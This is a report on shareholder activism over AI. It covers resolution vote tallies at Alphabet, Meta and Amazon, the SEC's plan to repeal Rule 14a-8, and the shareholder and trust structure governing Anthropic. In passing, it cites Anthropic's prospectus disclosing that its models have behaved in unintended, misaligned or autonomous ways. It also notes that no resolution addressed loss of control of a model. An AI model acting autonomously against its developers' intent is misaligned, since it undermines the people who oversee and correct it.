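The estimates of outside support at Alphabet and Meta are probably a little low, because they use the founders' share of all existing votes and some outside shareholders don't vote. If a tenth of the outside votes at Meta went unused, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast would rise from 60.8% to 63.3%, and outside support for the training data resolution from 26% to about 28%. The "outside" shareholders also include executives and employees who may be loyal to the founders.

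Glass Lewis reports that at Meta's 2026 meeting, the resolution on training data received 10.2% support and a proposal to give every Meta share one vote received 26.5%. Some accounts give about 27% for an AI resolution, but that figure seems to belong to the one-vote proposal. The two are easy to confuse because outside support for the training data resolution was also about 26%.

The proposal for equal votes had about 68% support among outside shareholders at Meta, and a similar one at Alphabet had about 66%. These shareholders are therefore quite willing to vote against management, but most don't do so on AI resolutions, which would have lost comfortably even without the founders' votes. Founder control is a serious obstacle, but it isn't currently the main reason these resolutions fail.

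### Why support looks as if it is collapsing

Average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Part of the fall comes from a change in which resolutions were on the ballot. The three companies together faced ten or more AI resolutions for the first time in 2026, and some of the new ones received very little support.

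Support held up much better for resolutions that came back for a second year. Between 2025 and 2026, support for the training data resolution went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. Support for the data center resolution at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. ICCR put the 2025 Amazon figure at 23%, perhaps because it counted abstentions differently. The average also depends on where investors file. In 2026, the same request got 18.4% at Amazon and 6.9% at Meta, though support among outside shareholders was nearly equal. Filing more resolutions at Meta therefore lowers the average.

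The larger fall in support from 2024 to 2025 is harder to dismiss. Shareholders had been losing interest in all environmental and social resolutions. Mishra found in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* that support for AI resolutions also fell, but less sharply, except for the few about the environment. BlackRock and Vanguard, among the largest shareholders of nearly every big US company, now oppose almost all such resolutions. Without their votes, a filer would need an overwhelming majority of the rest to win.

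The AI resolution most popular with outside shareholders in 2026 came from the political right, though a progressive investor could easily have written it. It asked Alphabet and Meta to assess the risks to their finances and to the public from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in AI. The financial risk was already clear from Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Opioid lawsuits had helped produce majorities for board reports in much the same way.

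At the low end, only about 8% of outside votes supported the request to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI. Glass Lewis suggests that investors worry about overloading audit committees and don't like to tell a board how to organize itself. This is plausible, but Glass Lewis is not a neutral observer, because many funds follow its voting advice. It also reports that a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon got 0.001% of the vote, which is so low that it may well be a misprint.

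### Palantir and Shopify

Catholic sisters took a human rights proposal to Palantir in June 2026, while immigrants and faith leaders rallied outside the company's New York office (Murphy, 2026, *Catholic sisters push Palantir on human rights*). ICCR's guide includes two Palantir resolutions. One requests a human rights impact assessment, mainly because US immigration authorities use Palantir's AI to find people to detain and deport. The other seeks an independent report on how the company checks whether its military customers use its products to violate human rights or the laws of war.

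Neither had a realistic chance of passing. Palantir's founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, have a special class of shares that gives them just under half the votes. If they vote no, a resolution needs practically every other vote to pass. Support among Palantir's other shareholders is therefore about twice the official figure, so an official 10% would mean about 20%.

In *Catholic sisters use shareholder activism to press Palantir, GM on human rights* (Stockman, 2026), Sister Susan Francois defends raising moral questions with boards because nobody knows "what the impact would be if those questions weren't on the table." She is right that votes don't measure every effect of a resolution. An executive might drop a contract to avoid defending it to the sisters at the annual meeting, without outsiders ever knowing. But her argument would justify any campaign, including one that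 achieved nothing.

The United Church of Canada, the country's largest Protestant denomination, brought an AI resolution to the e-commerce company Shopify in 2026. Shopify doesn't train frontier models, but like Meta, it has a founder who controls a large share of the votes. Tobi Lütke has a special share that keeps his voting power at 40%, so a resolution he opposes needs about 83% of the other votes to pass. At Meta, a resolution that Zuckerberg opposes can't pass, because it would get only 39.2% even if every other shareholder voted for it.

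### The risks that are missing

None of the resolutions above asked a company what it would do if it lost control of a model, or if a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Mishra lists 13 main subjects of AI resolutions from 2022 to 2025. Four are about climate, fossil fuels or water. The rest include child safety, misinformation, targeted advertising, the use of personal data, and effects on workers. Weapons development is on the list, but those resolutions are about selling AI to armies, not models that could give terrorists dangerous knowledge. Loss of control isn't on the list, although the list isn't exhaustive.

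The resolutions closest to frontier AI safety ask for board oversight of AI, which could in principle cover any risk. But the filers at Alphabet wrote mostly about human rights, along with regulation and the company's own AI policies. The CVS resolution on cyberattacks deals with a danger that frontier models increase, but it asks a drugstore chain to defend itself better rather than asking a developer to make its models less useful to hackers.

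There are several likely reasons for this gap. ICCR's members have worked on human rights and the environment for decades, so they know those subjects and have allies who can supply evidence. Existing harms are also easier to show to a skeptical fund manager. The misinformation resolution at Alphabet could cite lawsuits in three US jurisdictions and Brazil, and a test in which Google's model repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. Investors concerned about catastrophes have no similar list of cases to cite. And until SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026, only a few frontier developers were listed companies where investors could file resolutions.

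Nobody has tested whether shareholders would support a resolution on catastrophic risk from AI. It might get less support than other AI resolutions because the danger is harder to prove. But it could also attract investors who disagree on other issues. Conservative and progressive Christians are unlikely to join forces on AI bias, for example, but neither group has an obvious reason to oppose safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping someone make smallpox.

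### What companies did afterward

Small investors usually make the most progress through withdrawal agreements. ICCR reported that its members had reached 33 across all subjects by late February 2026, but its overview of the season doesn't single out any on AI. The two AI resolutions at Alphabet were still on course for a vote, and Amazon was trying to avoid a vote on the one it had received. Private agreements on AI may exist, since companies have become less willing to make public promises.

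The clearest agreement on AI dates from 2021. Religious investors had filed a resolution about Microsoft's sales of surveillance technology and other products to police and immigration authorities. They withdrew it when the company agreed to commission an independent review of the human rights effects, which the law firm Foley Hoag carried out. The investors deserve much of the credit because they had asked for almost exactly this. But Microsoft had promised only a review, and remained free to keep selling to the same customers.

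CBIS reports more practical results from pressing technology companies on child safety, which it began doing in 2017. It cites better tools for detecting abuse and limits on how strangers can contact children on some platforms. Investors seldom get companies to change their products. But parents, prosecutors and legislators were demanding the same changes at the time, and CBIS is judging its own work.

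In May 2024, five months after Arjuna's resolution won 21% of the vote at Microsoft, the company published its first annual report on responsible AI, covering how it tests its generative AI products and tries to limit the harm they do. Microsoft had promised the report in July 2023, as part of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. The vote may have made the report somewhat fuller, but it can't be the reason Microsoft decided to write one. An investor could still fairly describe the report as disclosure that followed a respectable vote, which shows how easily a campaign can seem to succeed.

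Companies can also reverse concessions to investors, as Alphabet did. In June 2020, investors lost a vote on creating a board committee to oversee human rights risks. Later that year, the company added civil and human rights to the duties of its existing audit committee, a reasonable compromise. According to the resolution in ICCR's guide, Alphabet removed those duties in October 2025, in a year when it was spending more than $75 billion, largely on AI. The investors who asked for formal oversight of AI in 2026 were partly trying to restore the oversight they had lost.

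## The US rule that lets shareholders put questions to a vote, and the plan to repeal it

Shareholders could force votes on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta because Rule 14a-8 required those companies to print shareholders' resolutions. On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed repealing the rule. The SEC had not made a final decision by early December, so investors preparing for the 2027 meetings don't know whether companies will still have to print their resolutions.

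### Who can file, and how often

The SEC adopted the first version of the rule in 1942. By then most shareholders voted by proxy, authorizing someone else, usually management, to vote their shares at a meeting they didn't attend. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the SEC thought a company misled shareholders if it asked for that authority without mentioning a resolution it knew someone else would raise.

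Under the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020), a shareholder can file a proposal with as little as $2,000 of stock if they have held it for at least three years. The minimum rises to $15,000 for those who have held for two years and $25,000 for one. Investors can't combine their holdings to qualify.

Most religious orders could afford $25,000 of Anthropic stock, about 300 shares at the offering price, but the waiting period is a bigger obstacle. Investors who bought in the public offerings can't qualify before June 2027 at SpaceX or November 2027 at Anthropic. If the repeal takes effect before those dates, they will never be able to use the rule at either company.

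A resolution needs a minimum level of support to be filed again. If shareholders voted on much the same subject in the past three years, a company can leave out a new resolution when support in the latest vote was below 5%. The threshold rises to 15% if they have voted on the subject twice in five years, and to 25% after three or more votes.

These percentages include the founders' votes. The resolution on AI training data won about 26% of outside shareholders' votes at both Alphabet and Meta in 2026, but less than 15% once the founders' votes were counted. It was at least the second vote on the subject at each company, so both could leave it out in 2027. At SpaceX, a resolution that Elon Musk opposed would need about 30% of the other shareholders' votes to reach 5%, and it could never reach 25%.

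### Is model safety "ordinary business"?

A company can also leave out a resolution on any of 13 substantive grounds, two of which are especially relevant to AI safety. The first is that the company has already "substantially implemented" the request. A developer with a published safety framework would surely say this about a vague demand for a safety policy. The second is that the resolution concerns the company's ordinary business.

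The SEC's *Amendments to Rules on Shareholder Proposals*, a 1998 release that courts still rely on, explains the ordinary business ground. That ground covers everyday tasks that shareholders can't practically oversee, such as hiring staff or choosing suppliers. It also covers micromanagement, when a resolution goes into complicated detail that shareholders as a group can't judge. A resolution about everyday business can still go to a vote if it focuses on a social issue important enough to transcend that business.

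Officials have changed their minds about which issues qualify. In 1951 SEC staff let the bus company Greyhound leave out a proposal to reconsider segregated seating in the South. Staff later sided with Dow Chemical against shareholders who wanted the company to stop making napalm during the Vietnam War. The shareholders went to court, and Dow eventually put the question to a vote.

AI has already passed this test once. The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024) reports that Apple and Disney argued that union proposals on AI concerned an ordinary choice of technology, but SEC staff disagreed. In 2025 the staff tightened the test, so an issue now has to be significant for the particular company. That shouldn't be a problem for a filer at a frontier developer, where AI is central to the business. However, safety decisions are also part of the developer's daily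 work, which makes the filer's case harder.

Three court rulings from 2026, described in Jones Day's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores The Need For Shareholder Proposal Reform* (2026), suggest where judges might draw the line:

- **UnitedHealth.** A Canadian charity asked for a report on how a decade of the insurer's acquisitions had affected health care. The judge let UnitedHealth leave it out, because such a broad request could take in mundane parts of the business.
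- **Chubb.** The campaign group As You Sow asked the insurer to consider recovering climate-related losses from the parties responsible. The judge thought decisions about recovering losses were at the core of an insurer's business, and sided with Chubb.
- **BJ's Wholesale Club.** New York State's pension fund asked the retailer to report within a year on the risk that its own-brand products contributed to deforestation. The judge found that the request focused on deforestation and ordered a vote.

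A resolution asking Microsoft to hold back each new model until a named evaluator has had three months to test it looks more like Chubb's case. Choosing when to release a model is central to an AI developer's business, and the fixed three-month period makes it easier to argue that the resolution micromanages the company. A request for a yearly report on how Microsoft stops its models from helping people make biological weapons looks more like BJ's, because it covers a single subject of clear public importance and leaves the methods to management.

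This is awkward for filers, because the evidence on investor pressure favors specific demands with short deadlines. They could put the focused request for a report on the ballot and make the specific demand in private talks, where the ordinary business ground doesn't apply.

Jones Day, which represents companies, thinks the test is circular. If a social issue is significant for a company, the company probably deals with it every day, which makes it ordinary business. This criticism is fair, and frontier AI may be the best example of it. The rulings are also weak precedents. Grannis, Wang and colleagues point out in *District Courts Weigh in on Shareholder Proposal Exclusions* that all three judges were only predicting which side would probably win.

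### After the referee left

Until November 2025, SEC staff settled most of these disputes through "no-action letters". A company that wanted to leave out a resolution asked the staff for a letter saying they wouldn't recommend enforcement against the company for doing so. The letters weren't binding, but they usually decided the matter. In 2025 the staff refused 31% of the requests they answered, according to Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

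On November 17, 2025, the staff stopped judging almost all such requests. They cited a lack of resources after that fall's government shutdown and said companies already had plenty of guidance. If a company declared that it had a "reasonable basis" for leaving out a resolution, the staff replied that they wouldn't object. They did not turn down any company that season. On August 14, 2026, they stopped replying altogether (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*).

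Shareholders filed about 789 resolutions in 2026, down from 951 in 2025, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026). Gibson Dunn, using different data, counts a fall from 802 to 640. In its figures, social resolutions fell from 247 to 161 and environmental ones from 147 to 96, about 35% each. But AI resolutions rose from 12 in 2024 to 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season*.

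The staff's withdrawal probably explains only part of the fall. Climate resolutions had already dropped from 126 in 2024 to 80 in 2025, before the change, and then fell to 37. Some filers also shifted to governance, presumably because governance resolutions win far more votes. Three groups that used to file mainly on environmental and social issues submitted 38 of them in 2026, up from 15.

Companies excluded 26% of the resolutions submitted, only slightly more than the 25% excluded the year before. Skadden's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (2026) says many companies had reasonable arguments for exclusion but decided it wasn't worth the effort because they expected the resolutions to lose anyway. The proxy adviser ISS had also warned that it might oppose directors who couldn't justify an exclusion, though it opposed none.

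Some companies were more determined than average to exclude resolutions. ICCR counted eight companies, including Axon, that tried to drop resolutions on political spending. Amazon planned to leave out seven resolutions, on subjects including AI, human rights, lobbying and plastic pollution, according to Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*.

A filer who objects to an exclusion now has to sue. Jones Day counted six lawsuits by May, compared with roughly 165 exclusions that season. Three ended in settlements and one in a win for the filer. AT&T settled nine days after shareholders sued it, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following The SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026). Suing seems to work fairly well for filers who can afford it, but most convents, unlike state pension funds, don't have lawyers.

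Withdrawn resolutions fell from 106 to 46, which may be the worst news for religious investors, who rely on withdrawal agreements. A company that can leave a resolution off the ballot without asking anyone has less reason to bargain. Gibson Dunn warns that the figures may not be comparable, because some companies reached agreements in 2026 without formally recording them.

### The case for repeal and the case against

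The SEC's main argument for repeal concerns its legal authority. In 1934, Congress gave it the power to regulate how companies and others ask shareholders for their proxies. SEC chairman Atkins (2026) says in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* that this power never included deciding which questions belong on the ballot, and that states should decide that.

Better Markets, an advocacy group, replied that decades of court rulings support the rule, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Investor advocates say SEC ignores courts in move to end shareholder votes* (2026). In the clearest of these, a 1947 decision against Transamerica, an appeals court upheld the SEC's authority and made the company print certain proposals even though its bylaws effectively let management refuse. However, that is one old ruling from one appeals court. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to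 interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so neither the SEC's old view of its powers nor its new one would bind a court.

The SEC also gives policy reasons for repeal in case its legal argument fails. One, according to its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), is that the federal rule has held back state law. A later SEC could reverse a repeal based on policy, but if the courts agreed that the SEC never had the power to adopt the rule, only Congress could bring it back.

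The argument that repeal would save companies money is weaker. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, reports that the SEC expects repeal to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per resolution. In 2025, Alphabet spent that much about every four hours on capital investment, largely for AI. McRitchie, who has long filed shareholder resolutions and opposes repeal, complains that the SEC put no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. He cites the research on close votes, in which passing a governance proposal raised a company's share price by 1.3%.

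That evidence is good for governance proposals, but we can learn little from it about whether a resolution on AI is worth $49,000 to anyone. A better argument for values-driven investors is that New York City's pension funds used this rule in a campaign, after which polluters cut their toxic releases by about 15%.

Business groups object to more than the expense. Malinconico, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says special interests abuse the process and that repeal would stop SEC policy from swinging whenever the presidency changes hands. Those swings do make the rule hard for everyone to plan around. But the old system had defenders on both sides. The Council of Institutional Investors, in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026), called the staff a fair arbiter and argued that companies also benefited from the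 staff's opinions.

The public comment period closed on November 20. McRitchie thinks a final vote could come before the 2027 meetings, though in June Zepralka and colleagues doubted that any change could take effect by then. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) cites experts who say lawsuits might pause a repeal. Congress could pass a resolution to overturn a repeal, but President Trump could veto it. In December 2025 he ordered the SEC to consider revising or rescinding its shareholder proposal rules.

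### Votes on resolutions that management leaves out

The SEC also wants to change the rules for resolutions that aren't on management's ballot. A shareholder can already send out a rival ballot and raise the resolution at the meeting. If the shareholder gives notice in time and asks enough other shareholders for their votes, management can't use the ballots it has collected to vote against the resolution.

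According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), the SEC's plan would let management vote shareholders' shares on a resolution if it described the resolution, said how it intended to vote, and gave shareholders a box to check to opt out. One box could cover every such resolution at the meeting.

Suppose investors with 20% of the votes return the rival ballot in favor of a resolution, and investors with 60% return management's ballot. Today the count would be 20 to 0 in favor. Under the SEC's plan, if a tenth of the second group checked the box, management could cast the other 54% against, and the resolution would get only 27% of the votes cast. Companies currently print resolutions on their own ballots to avoid the risk of a 20-to-0 loss, and the SEC wants to relieve them of that pressure.

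Atkins says the box would give shareholders more control, because they can't now opt out when management has this authority. A fund that reads its ballot carefully would gain that control, but management would get the votes of everyone who overlooked the box.

### Delaware and Texas

If the federal rule is repealed, the law of the state where a company is incorporated will determine what shareholders can propose. About 65% of S&P 500 companies were incorporated in Delaware in 2024, and Anthropic is too. Delaware law lets shareholders raise proper business at a meeting, but it doesn't generally require a company to print their resolutions on its own ballot. Whether a company had to do so would depend on its bylaws, which the board can often change without a shareholder vote. The law firm Jones Day expects some companies to let directors decide which resolutions shareholders see.

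Mondaq's *Chairman Atkins' Bid to Reframe Shareholder Proposals Puts Delaware in the Crosshairs* describes a theory that Delaware law recognizes only binding shareholder votes, which would rule out non-binding resolutions. The Delaware Supreme Court has never ruled on this, and no company used the argument in 2026, even though Atkins had encouraged it. If the theory prevailed, shareholders, who already can't order a board to publish a safety report, would no longer be able to file a resolution requesting one.

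Texas already lets companies set a much higher barrier. Under a 2025 law, a listed company based there can require a shareholder or group to own $1 million of its stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for at least six months. It can also require them to ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. The $1 million minimum is 500 times the smallest holding that Rule 14a-8 accepts, although several religious orders could pool their shares to reach it.

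SpaceX is a Texas corporation. If it used this law, a shareholder filing a proposal could meet the 67% condition by writing to Musk alone, because he has over 80% of the votes, though he could then vote against the proposal.

Atkins welcomes competition between states to write sensible rules. Webb and Gambetta spoke to investors and others, some of whom fear a race to the bottom. That seems more likely, because a company's management usually proposes where to incorporate, so states that want its business have a strong reason to please management.

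### What would still work

Shareholders would still elect directors after a repeal, so investors could still campaign against them. Some of what the New York funds achieved would also remain. About 800 companies, up from six, now have bylaws that let large, long-term shareholders put their own nominees on the company's ballot, which repeal wouldn't change.

But campaigning against directors is getting harder in other ways. Small investors used to post open letters to fellow shareholders on the SEC's website, but in January 2026 SEC staff said they would object to these voluntary filings. The SEC now proposes to abolish them. In 2025 the staff suggested that a big fund that presses management might have to file much more detailed reports on its shareholding. Some large funds have become more cautious in private talks as a result.

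Shareholders could still raise a resolution from the floor where state law and the bylaws allow it. But most funds vote before the meeting, so a filer who wants their votes would have to pay for a rival ballot. A&O Shearman's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Relief Process* expects well-resourced investors to threaten more intrusive tactics against companies that exclude too many resolutions. Hedge funds and large pension funds can make that threat credibly, but small religious orders can't, so repeal would make the orders more dependent on bigger allies.

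Delaware law also lets shareholders see company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement, if they have some evidence of it. In 2025 the state narrowed this right mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and papers prepared for directors. After an AI accident, these might still show whether the board had seen the safety test results before a release, but the company can demand that the shareholder keep them confidential.

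Finally, investors can ask companies to promise to keep printing shareholder resolutions. Microsoft has agreed with the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), the conservative group behind the training data resolutions, to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027. The promise lasts only about another year, but it matters because Microsoft is one of the two major AI companies where outside shareholders could win a vote. Amazon is the other, but it excluded resolutions in 2026, so it seems unlikely to offer a similar promise.

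## Anthropic: what its shareholders can and cannot do

Repealing Rule 14a-8 would matter less to investors at Anthropic than at most companies, because they can't win a vote there. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that holders of ordinary shares generally can't affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote." But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its shareholders can sue on grounds that aren't available to shareholders in Alphabet or Meta.

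### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only one. Its registration statement describes them, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains some of the details.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
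| F | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors, from a single share | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's charitable fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

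The general vote covers almost everything that shareholders decide, including resolutions and the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

Suppose a church fund files a resolution asking for an outside evaluation of every new model. If the founders vote their Class F share against it, the resolution gets 49.9% and fails even if every Class A share backs it. But each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that the offer price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. About a third of those are Class N, so the founders have at least 14% of the Class A votes. If they cast those against the resolution too, it can get at most about 43%.

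A resolution with 26% of the outside votes, like the ones on AI training data at Alphabet and Meta, would therefore get about 11% of all votes at Anthropic. It would need about 12% of the outside votes to reach the 5% required to refile it, and 58% to reach the 25% required after three votes.

Persuading the founders might be easier. Four of the seven could apparently pass a resolution by themselves, because a majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes. If no four agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so the other shareholders would decide. For example, a resolution with 60% of the Class A votes would also get about 60% of the Class F votes and pass.

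The seven who control the votes don't include Ben Mann, who also helped found Anthropic. In *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, Dina (2026) quotes the company as saying it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

Issuing more stock can't dilute the Class F share, which disappears only after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Class A holders would then decide ordinary votes and elect three directors, while the Trust would keep choosing the other four. Vonk notes that the share could disappear in five years or in thirty, so investors worried about the next few models can't count on it.

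The Class F share didn't exist until the public offering. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement. Those shareholders could bargain over it, but people who bought shares in November could only accept it or not buy.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's power to choose directors matters more than any shareholder resolution, because a majority of the board can delay a model or replace the chief executive. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the Trust, says that the Trust could at first elect one of five directors and that the number was to rise gradually to three. Nicholas Zinner, a newsletter writer, reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the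 Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February.

The Trust's right to elect a director has little effect if it leaves the seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October. The board then had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

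The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and they appoint new trustees themselves by majority vote. There are four at present, with one vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, advises the US government on national security.

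Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. But they could hire people who are, and two of them have spent years on national security, which covers some of the same dangers.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The trustees would apparently have to stop them through the directors they elect. Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and those directors can then vote against the action.

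It is less clear who can overrule the Trust. loops read the charter that applied before the offering and found no provision for other shareholders to do so. They could turn the Trust's special share into an ordinary one only with the Trust's consent. But the agreement that created the Trust lets a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers, according to the lawyers quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, who call this "a kind of failsafe." Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. This may be one of the limited matters on which employees vote.

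Class A holders can't reach even a simple majority without the founders, so they can't use the failsafe on their own if its threshold depends on the general vote. As of early October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and loops urged it to do so. Publishing it would show investors exactly how secure the Trust is, with little downside for Anthropic.

The lawyers also explained that the company can sue the trustees for neglecting their duties, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. Their list doesn't include people whom a dangerous model might harm.

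Even so, the trustees may be the best audience values-driven investors have at Anthropic. The trustees have no money at stake, which in the economic model of voting makes people more willing to support worthwhile precautions. A religious order could make its moral argument to them without recasting it in financial terms. The trustees don't have to reply, though, and the order would still have to convince them that the danger is real.

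### What public benefit law adds

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. McRitchie, the veteran filer of shareholder resolutions, sued Meta's directors, arguing that they put Meta's profits above the interests of shareholders whose money was spread across the whole market. A Delaware judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2024, so a universal owner can't expect much help from the law at Meta.

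Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's, and Delaware law gives shareholders two ways to follow up on this.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must give the company's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well it did. The board chooses the standards and judges the results, and nobody outside has to check them unless the company's charter or bylaws require it. The Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who think this kind of structure leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Investors can at least compare one statement with the next and ask why a standard has disappeared.

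The second is a lawsuit under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which lets shareholders sue to enforce the balance if they own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic would cost about $30 billion, and $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares.

Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach $2 million, so 40 religious orders with $50,000 each would qualify. Rule 14a-8 doesn't let shareholders combine their holdings. Unlike the rule, the law on these suits has no waiting period, though shareholders suing on the company's behalf generally must have owned stock when the board made the decision they object to.

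Winning a lawsuit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. If Anthropic's directors read and discussed a safety report, then approved a model that an outside evaluator considered too dangerous, a judge wouldn't decide whether the evaluator was right. The directors satisfy their duty if they informed themselves, had no disqualifying personal interest, and made a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. AI researchers disagree so much about the risks that the directors could almost always find sensible people who agreed with them. They could also point to any rival that had released a similar model.

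Several other rules favor the directors. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give them a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, getting the balance wrong doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith, so directors will rarely have to pay damages. The plaintiffs could still ask for a court order, but by the time they got one, the model might have been in use for months. No Delaware court appears to have ruled against a board for getting the balance wrong.

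A plaintiff would have the strongest case against a board that approved a release without looking at the test results, because those directors couldn't claim to be informed. Board minutes might show that they hadn't looked, and shareholders have some right to see the minutes. The possibility of a suit therefore gives directors a good reason to read the results and record that they did, but little reason to decide differently.

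Someone who wants Anthropic to take fewer precautions can sue under the same law. A hedge fund could buy $2 million of stock much more easily than a group of nuns could, then complain that the board had sacrificed too much profit by delaying a model. The judge should defer to the directors in that case too. So the law usefully protects careful directors but does little to make careless ones change. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders," which is why the company created the Trust.

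### An attempt to delay the offering

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, tried to influence Anthropic before its initial public offering. It urged the company to delay the offering and published separate appeals asking Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the banks arranging it, to postpone. On November 10, it also published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. It wanted the delay because of safety concerns, according to *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*.

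The timing looked promising because, in theory, refusing to buy new shares has the most effect when other buyers are hesitating. Technology shares had fallen sharply a few days earlier, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company might have to accept less than the $1.5 trillion valuation it wanted.

SOC's letter to investors had no visible effect on Anthropic's offering. On November 18, eight days after the letter, Anthropic set the price at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The banks also bought all the extra shares they had the option to buy, according to Anthropic. The only possible sign of weak demand was that retail investors in Europe, including Switzerland, got only about an eighth of the maximum set aside for the European offering. Vonk notes that this could reflect how Anthropic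 allocated the shares.

SOC's letters may have had a small effect on the price Anthropic got, since nobody knows what it would have been without them. But granting SOC's request would have been very expensive. The banks would have had to put off their fees, and Anthropic would have had to wait for more than $90 billion in a volatile market. SOC also had little new to tell buyers about the danger. The first risk listed in Anthropic's own prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways and may do so again. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in the filing about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Investors bought the shares anyway, which suggests that campaigns that rely on frightening shareholders with disclosures may struggle.

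SOC might have done better with a smaller request, such as publication of the trust agreement before the sale. Now that the shares trade on the stock market, an investor who refuses to buy them has even less to bargain with than SOC had in November.

### Going through Amazon and Alphabet

Values-driven investors could also press Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. Nicholas Zinner puts their stakes after the offering at 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, before the banks bought their extra shares. At the offer price, those stakes were worth roughly $220 billion and $200 billion. Many values-driven investors already own shares in Amazon and in Alphabet, Google's parent.

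Neither company has a general vote at Anthropic, because both hold Class N stock. If activists persuaded Amazon to sell its stake to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally become Class A and gain votes. But those votes would be part of the same 49.9%, so the founders would keep their majority and every other Class A holder would have a slightly smaller share of the vote.

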